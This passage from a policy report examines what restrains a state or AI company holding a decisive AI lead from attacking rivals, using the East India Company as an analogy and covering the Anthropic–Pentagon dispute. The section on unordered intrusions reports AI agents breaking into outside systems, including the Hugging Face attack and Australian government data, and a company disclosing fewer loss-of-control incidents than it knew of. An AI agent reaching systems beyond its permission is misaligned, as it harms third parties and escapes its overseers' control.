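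China's leader would need fewer people's consent to launch an attack. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party, the state and the body that commands the armed forces. The national legislature has never rejected a government budget, and no independent court could rule an attack unlawful. The law requires Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work. An engineer who wanted to warn the public would have no free press to turn to, and voters could not remove the government afterwards.

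Other senior officials could still object, as Khrushchev's colleagues did when they removed him in 1964. Weeks's research suggests that leaders of single-party states have to take such officials into account. But Xi has dismissed several of China's most senior generals since 2023, which may have made the others more cautious about disagreeing with him. The argument by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is especially worrying here, because if an autocrat is restrained at home mainly by needing soldiers and officials to cooperate, replacing them with AI would remove a larger share of the restraint on him than it would on a democratic leader.

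Foreign governments already restrain China's AI development by refusing to sell it the best chips and chipmaking machines. This makes a Chinese lead less likely, but gives them little influence over what China would do with one. A Chinese leader could also decide against an attack for reasons unrelated to domestic politics, such as fear of American nuclear weapons.

An American project would differ most from a Chinese one after someone exposed it. Congress could hold hearings and cut off money, newspapers could investigate, and voters could vote the president's party out of office. Before exposure, the two might look much alike, with a few officials acting on information that nobody else could check. American democracy might not reassure Chinese officials much in any case, since an elected American government attacked Iran twice during negotiations.

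## An AI lead held by a company

Private companies built the most capable AI systems of 2026. Few companies have had the means to start a war. The best documented of these is the English East India Company, which conquered much of India between the 1750s and the 1850s.

### How the East India Company went to war

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1661 Charles II gave it the right to make war and peace with non-Christian peoples, and later charters let it raise armies. The Crown kept some control on paper. According to *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes, terms set in the 1690s allowed the Crown to revoke three of the Company's charters with three years' warning.

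In 1757 Robert Clive, an East India Company officer, led about 3,000 soldiers and defeated the ruler of Bengal. In 1765 the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for an army of about 200,000 men by 1803. In a collection of documents on the period, Muir (1915) called the years from 1756 to 1765 a time of "power without responsibility".

Clive himself doubted that a company should rule so much territory. In a letter of January 1759, he urged the elder William Pitt to have the Crown take over, according to Chandra's thesis on how the British government supervised the Company. The Crown took over in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

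Ships took about six months to sail from London to Calcutta, so an official who asked for permission to fight might wait a year for the answer. Distance was also a problem within India. A law of 1773 required the Company's governments in Bombay and Madras to get Calcutta's consent before starting a war, except in an emergency. In 1775 Bombay promised to put its own candidate in charge of the Marathas, a powerful confederacy in western India, and sent troops without asking Calcutta. Calcutta condemned the agreement, but the Company's directors in London, who stood to gain territory from it, approved.

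Parliament tried again in 1784 with Pitt's India Act. The Act created a Board of Control, with up to six members of Parliament under a senior cabinet minister, to direct the Company's affairs in India (Banglapedia, *Pitt’s India Act, 1784*). The Act called conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy" of the nation. It barred the governor-general from starting a war without orders from London, unless an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the British or an ally they had promised to defend.

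The ban did not hold for long. The Act allowed Governor-General Cornwallis to fight Tipu Sultan of Mysore from 1790 because Tipu had attacked a British ally. A later governor-general, Richard Wellesley, had a weaker excuse. In 1798 he learned that Tipu had asked France for troops. Only about a hundred volunteers had come, and Wellesley wanted to attack before more could follow. This was a preventive motive in Levy's sense. Wellesley ordered an army to assemble that June, months before anyone in London could object. The instructions that later arrived from London allowed him to strike first if Tipu was preparing for war.

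The East India Company's directors could punish a governor-general for a war, but only after he had fought it. Wellesley conquered Mysore in 1799 and went to war with the Marathas in 1803. The directors, alarmed by the debts, turned against him, and he left India in 1805. In 1844 they recalled another governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, a year after he annexed Sindh. Britain kept control of both Mysore and Sindh.

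British ministers also used the Company to wage war, under a rule meant to let the government restrain it. In 1838 Governor-General Auckland sent an army to replace the ruler of Afghanistan, mainly for fear of Russian influence there. John Hobhouse, the minister who ran the Board of Control, supported the war and later claimed responsibility for it. The Board could send its orders through a Secret Committee of no more than three directors, so the other directors need not know. India's taxpayers paid most of the cost, which spared ministers a difficult request to Parliament.

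### What an AI company has instead of voters and allies

No AI company has a charter to make war, but one with a large lead in cyberattack capabilities could do serious damage without soldiers. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, includes "subnational actors" among those whose ability to project force may change because of AI.

The restraints on democratic governments described in this report mostly do not apply to such a company. Nobody elects its chief executive, no legislature has to authorise its actions, and no law requires it to brief an intelligence committee. It has no treaty allies, although foreign governments can fine it, exclude it from their markets or close its local data centres.

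A company also has less reason to attack than a state does. When its lead shrinks, it loses customers and perhaps its independence, but no foreign army threatens it. Its leaders might still want to sabotage a rival if they thought the rival's AI was dangerous, or if they expected the winner of the AI race to take the whole market.

A company's leaders might also worry less than a government about retaliation, because other people would suffer most of it. In the earlier two-period example, a government gains nothing by attacking if its chance of winning will fall only from 0.9 to 0.6, because an attack and peace are both worth 170. If a company took the same gains but bore only 2 of the 10 lost in the fighting, an attack would be worth 178 to it and peace still 170. Few companies could capture all the gains, but the example shows why a company might accept a risk that its own government would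 refuse.

### Criminal law

American law makes it a crime to access other people's computers without authorisation, including many computers abroad. A law dating from 1794 also forbids anyone in the United States to prepare a military expedition against a country with which the United States is at peace. The penalty is up to three years in prison. Courts do not appear to have decided whether a cyberattack counts as a military expedition.

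These laws give executives a personal reason to refuse, which a president ordering the same operation would not have. They also make it risky for engineers to help. But the executive branch decides whether to prosecute, and the president can pardon federal crimes. The computer crime law also exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work by government agencies, so a company working for one might be covered. Criminal law therefore restrains a company that defies the government much better than one that has its quiet approval.

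Both laws also depend on what people knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an AI system breaks into a computer without being told to.

### When the state is responsible

Under international law, a state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do. Under the 2001 articles of the UN's International Law Commission, a company's attack counts as the state's own mainly if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if the law had given the company governmental powers, or if the state later adopted the attack as its own. The East India Company would clearly have met the second condition, because its charter allowed it to make war.

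An American AI company with defence contracts would be a harder case. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for everything they did. To be responsible for particular operations, it would have needed effective control of them. By that standard, buying a company's software does not make the government responsible for an attack it did not direct.

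A president could change this by praising the attack. In 1980 the same court held Iran responsible for students' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran because Iran's leaders endorsed it and kept the hostages. The court also ruled in 1949, in a case about mines off Albania, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign countries. If American officials knew of a company's attack and could have stopped it, the United States might have broken that duty even though the attack was not legally its own.

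The victim might retaliate against the United States whatever the lawyers concluded. It would see an attack from American data centres by a company that sells to the Pentagon, and it could not easily find out who gave the order. Chinese officials, whose own companies must assist state intelligence work, might find it hard to believe that an American company had acted alone. They would also know that Washington has denied its part in secret operations before. The United States itself invaded Afghanistan after 11 September 2001 because the Taliban had sheltered the attackers, without waiting for proof that the Taliban had directed the attacks.

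Washington could reduce this danger by arresting those responsible and quickly sharing evidence with the victim. That would be difficult if the victim expected a second attack within hours, or if the evidence would reveal how the company's best model worked. The American public could then face a war that neither Congress nor the president had chosen.

### Boards, investors and staff

A board can dismiss a chief executive much faster than Congress can remove a president. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The staff had more power than the directors, but they used it to protect him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

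Employees have also limited what their company would do for the military. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and in 2025 Google dropped its general pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Staff continued to speak out in 2026. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to court records collected by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. AI company employees also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter about the speed of development. Legislators can learn from public letters that insiders are worried, but the letters are weaker evidence that the signatories would refuse a particular order, especially a secret one. A company that automates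 its research will also need fewer people's cooperation.

Investors in an AI company would lose money if it faced prosecution or a foreign attack on its data centres, but they also lose money when it falls behind. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report based on AFP, that Anthropic announced a deliberate slowdown soon after listing its shares. Each new model would get six extra weeks of safety work. The company estimated its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so the delay used up a noticeable part of it. But the policy ran only until January, when the company would review it.

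OpenAI likewise decided on its own to restrict the strongest cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. This made it harder for customers to misuse the model, but it did not limit what OpenAI could do with its own copy, and OpenAI could lift the restriction at any time.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a company's systems could attack an outsider without any executive deciding to do so. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days. The East India Company's directors lost control of their officers because letters travelled slowly, while OpenAI lost control of its agents because they did a great deal before people understood what was happening.

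California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded within weeks. He announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

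According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If this is right, a state official with legal powers found out about roughly three times as many incidents as the company had disclosed voluntarily. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the claims.

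In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

In one of the alleged intrusions, according to the complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Australia is an American ally with little reason to suspect an attack. A Chinese or Russian ministry that discovered a similar intrusion might have assumed that American intelligence was responsible.

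California wants fines of $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the fines would total only $400,000. It might count far more, for instance one for every person misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably restrain the company more than the fines would.

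Federal officials relied mainly on promises. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January 2027. They also agreed to introduce controls to keep models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways". The accord is aimed at accidents, though an auditor might also notice a deliberate attack. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

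### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI company can also try to restrain the government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would attack without a person making the decision.

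In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

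On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain and stop anyone connected with the department from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the two threats treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

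Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. Trump also gave the final order to attack Iran that afternoon. The dispute did not delay the war, and the government had given itself up to six months to phase out Claude.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The court found little evidence for this. Once the department had a model, Anthropic could not monitor its use, change it or switch it off, so its restrictions were only promises in a contract. Amodei had said publicly that the department, not private companies, made military decisions. The government's best evidence was Under Secretary Emil Michael's statement that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said officials would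 have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. That arrangement would have been close to a veto over particular operations.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. A month later an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about a designation under another law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes the difference to the wording of the two laws. The law before Judge Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Two of the three appeal judges decided that a company could manipulate a product without bad motives, by training a model to refuse some tasks.

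The majority worried that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling would force contractors to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats.

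The case was still unsettled in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials from both parties' administrations supported the request. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

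The government has a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president who uses force badly but cannot remove Amodei. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The government's argument justifies buying from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department could do. It is a less convincing reason to stop other military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth's original order did.

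Anthropic's limits would not have stopped a preventive war even if the government had accepted them. They allowed offensive cyber operations and did not address who could attack whom, or why. Anthropic did not claim the right to approve wars, but its ban on autonomous warfare could still have helped indirectly by preserving one condition for restraint, the involvement of people who can refuse to kill.

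The appeals ruling may matter more for proposals to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. If training a model to refuse tasks can make its developer a supply chain risk, few contractors will want to supply such a model unless Congress requires it.

### If the company acts alone

A company that used its lead without the government's approval would have to consult fewer people than any democratic leader in the earlier cases. It would also have fewer means. The state could arrest its executives and interfere with the electricity, land and chips it needs, which makes a long campaign very unlikely. A single act of sabotage is easier to imagine, since it could be over before officials knew about it.

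The East India Company's officers could count on forgiveness if they won. An AI company might hope for the same if it crippled a Chinese project that many in Washington feared. Officials could weaken that hope by stating beforehand that they would prosecute even a successful attack.

### If the state takes over

The state could take control of a company's lead by law, by contract or by threat. American presidents cannot simply seize a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Cipher Brief (2026) says the United States would have to pass a bill to put its technology companies to work for the military, whereas China could put its own to work at once. This understates American power, because Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with an existing law, the Defense Production Act. No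 court has decided whether that law can force a company to remove a model's restrictions.

After a government takeover, the rules on covert action and military operations would apply, and some legislators would have to be told about an attack. But criminal law would no longer prohibit an operation that the president had lawfully authorised, and much of the project might become secret. The history of India gives little reason to think that governments are more restrained than companies. Britain invaded Afghanistan again in 1878, once more from fear of Russia, after the Crown had ruled India for twenty years and the telegraph had reached it.

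### If the company can refuse

The remaining possibility is that the company keeps its lead and the government has to ask for help. The company then becomes a further veto on the state, in addition to Congress and allies. This works only if the government cannot go elsewhere. The Pentagon had contracts with four AI companies, and by September 2026 it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports. If each supplier decides independently, the chance that all of them refuse falls quickly:

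| Companies able to do the work | All refuse, if each refuses half the time | All refuse, if each refuses four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% |

Companies do not really decide independently. They may all refuse because their researchers share the same scruples, or all agree because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Competitors can also keep similar limits without a public fight. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the press later published. How much these protections restrain the military depends on the contract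 language and on who interprets it.

A company's refusal would have the most effect if the company were far ahead of every competitor, because the government would have no substitute. But the government would also have its strongest reason to take the company over. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon partly because the Pentagon had other suppliers, which also meant that the refusal could prevent little.

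Congress could make the veto last longer by protecting companies that decline certain military work, or by writing some of their limits into law. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A limit in a statute would bind every supplier and address the complaint that unelected executives are deciding how the country fights.
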